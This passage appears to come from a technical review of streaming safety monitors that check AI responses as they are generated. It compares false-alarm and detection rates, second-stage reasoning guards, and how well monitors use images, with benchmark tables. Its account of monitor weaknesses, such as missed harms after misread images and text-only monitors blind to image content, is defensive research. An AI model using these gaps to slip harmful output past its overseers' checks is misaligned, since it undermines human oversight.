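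PGuard's results suggest that its alarms persist. In the version that keeps a running average of earlier activations, more than 95% of flagged samples contained at least 20 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, and about 93% had a run of 50. In the version without a memory, only 60% to 69% had a run of 50. The test didn't separate correct alarms from false ones, so it doesn't show whether requiring a longer run would improve accuracy.

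A second check with different information can correct persistent errors better than more checks by the same monitor. In FreoStream, a flagged passage triggers a model that predicts how the response will continue, reasons about its safety and gives its own verdict. The response stops only if this model agrees with the monitor. Adding the second check cut needless blocking from 28.7% to 7.2%, while attack success rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The model writing the response continues during this reasoning, so the software has to withhold the new text from the user.

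*PGuard* describes a similar arrangement. On harmless responses from the Alpaca dataset, the monitor flagged 0.215%, and a separate reasoning guard reduced this to 0.056%. The second guard saw only flagged responses, so it required little computation but could not catch anything the monitor had missed.

Many of the false alarm rates above come from short responses. SentGuard's 7.41% corresponds to about 0.5% per check if an average response has 16 independent checks. At that rate, a 2,000-token response would have about 200 checks and a 62% chance of a false alarm. Correlation between checks probably makes the true figure much lower, but measuring the difference would require a test on long harmless responses. SCM and Kelp had a training limit of 4,096 tokens, so their accuracy at 20,000 tokens is uncertain for harmful responses too.

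### Whether the monitor sees the image

SentGuard, HaloGuard 2.0, SCM and Qwen3Guard read only text. That is enough if the harm is explicit in the response, but they may miss it if a user sends a photograph of a weapon and the answer refers only to "the part on the left". A monitor for multimodal models can either process the image directly or read the activations of the model it protects, which already combine image and text.

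Kelp reads activations, and its developers tested it on five multimodal models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared it with other monitors, including small classifiers that took only text as input. The table gives F1 scores for the setting where a single flagged token stops the response.

| Monitor | Information about the image | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | None | 0.770 | 0.786 |
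| DeBERTa | None | 0.757 | 0.794 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Processes the image | 0.708 | 0.745 |
| Kelp | Model's activations | 0.802 | 0.803 |

Kelp did best, but the text classifiers were close behind, so the image added little here. The labels could not have shown much more benefit from the image, because a language model assigned them after reading the request, the response and any harmful words extracted from the image, without seeing the image itself. The scores are also less impressive than they look. Three other streaming monitors all scored about 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.746 on FigStep, which a monitor would get by flagging every response if 55% and 60% of the responses, respectively, were harmful.

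PGuard also reads activations, and can score the text every 10 tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, its best version had an F1 score of 0.798 on responses to requests with images, compared with 0.644 for the version without a memory and 0.505 for Llama Guard 4. On ordinary image tasks, such as describing a photograph, the three versions stopped between 0.07% and 0.18% of harmless responses. These tasks rarely involve dangerous subjects, so the rate would probably be higher for harmless but sensitive questions. Such monitors add little computation (PGuard slowed a 122-billion-parameter model by at most 2.3%), but they probably inherit the model's mistakes about the image. For example, if the model mistakes a weapon for a toy, its activations may not contain the information needed to detect the harm.

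*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a separate monitor with its own vision encoder. It reads the image, the request and the response so far after each sentence, and a check on text takes about 68 milliseconds. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. In a test on complete inputs, images mainly caused more false alarms. Precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while recall fell only from 87.1% to 81.9%.

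Na found that GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, took about 10 seconds per verdict, far too long to run after every sentence. When giving its verdict, it put only about 6% of its attention on the image, although the image made up 47% of its input. Na cautions that low attention doesn't prove the guard ignored the image. The guard did better than ResponseGuard on requests consisting only of an image.

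The reasons such guards give are often wrong about the image. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) tested eight methods for generating safety explanations on four sets of harmful and harmless memes. They split each explanation into claims about the image and checked every claim. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B simply reasoned before deciding, the image supported 73% to 81% of its claims, depending on the set. The 32-billion-parameter version did no better, at 69% to 81%.

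One method that let the 7-billion-parameter model crop and enlarge parts of the image raised the accuracy of its verdicts on one set from 66.4% to 78.9%, but the share of supported claims in its descriptions fell slightly. Most errors in the descriptions concerned details, such as an object's attributes or its relation to other objects. Even when the description was correct, the guards were more likely to flag a harmless meme than to miss a harmful one.

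These guards classified a fixed image and text, not a response in progress. When a monitor checks a response as it is generated, an error from misreading the image is especially likely to persist, because the image is the same at every check. For example, a monitor that mistakes a kitchen knife for a weapon in a threatening scene could give high scores throughout a harmless answer. Requiring two or even 20 high scores in a row would not prevent this false alarm, but adding a second guard with a different vision encoder might.
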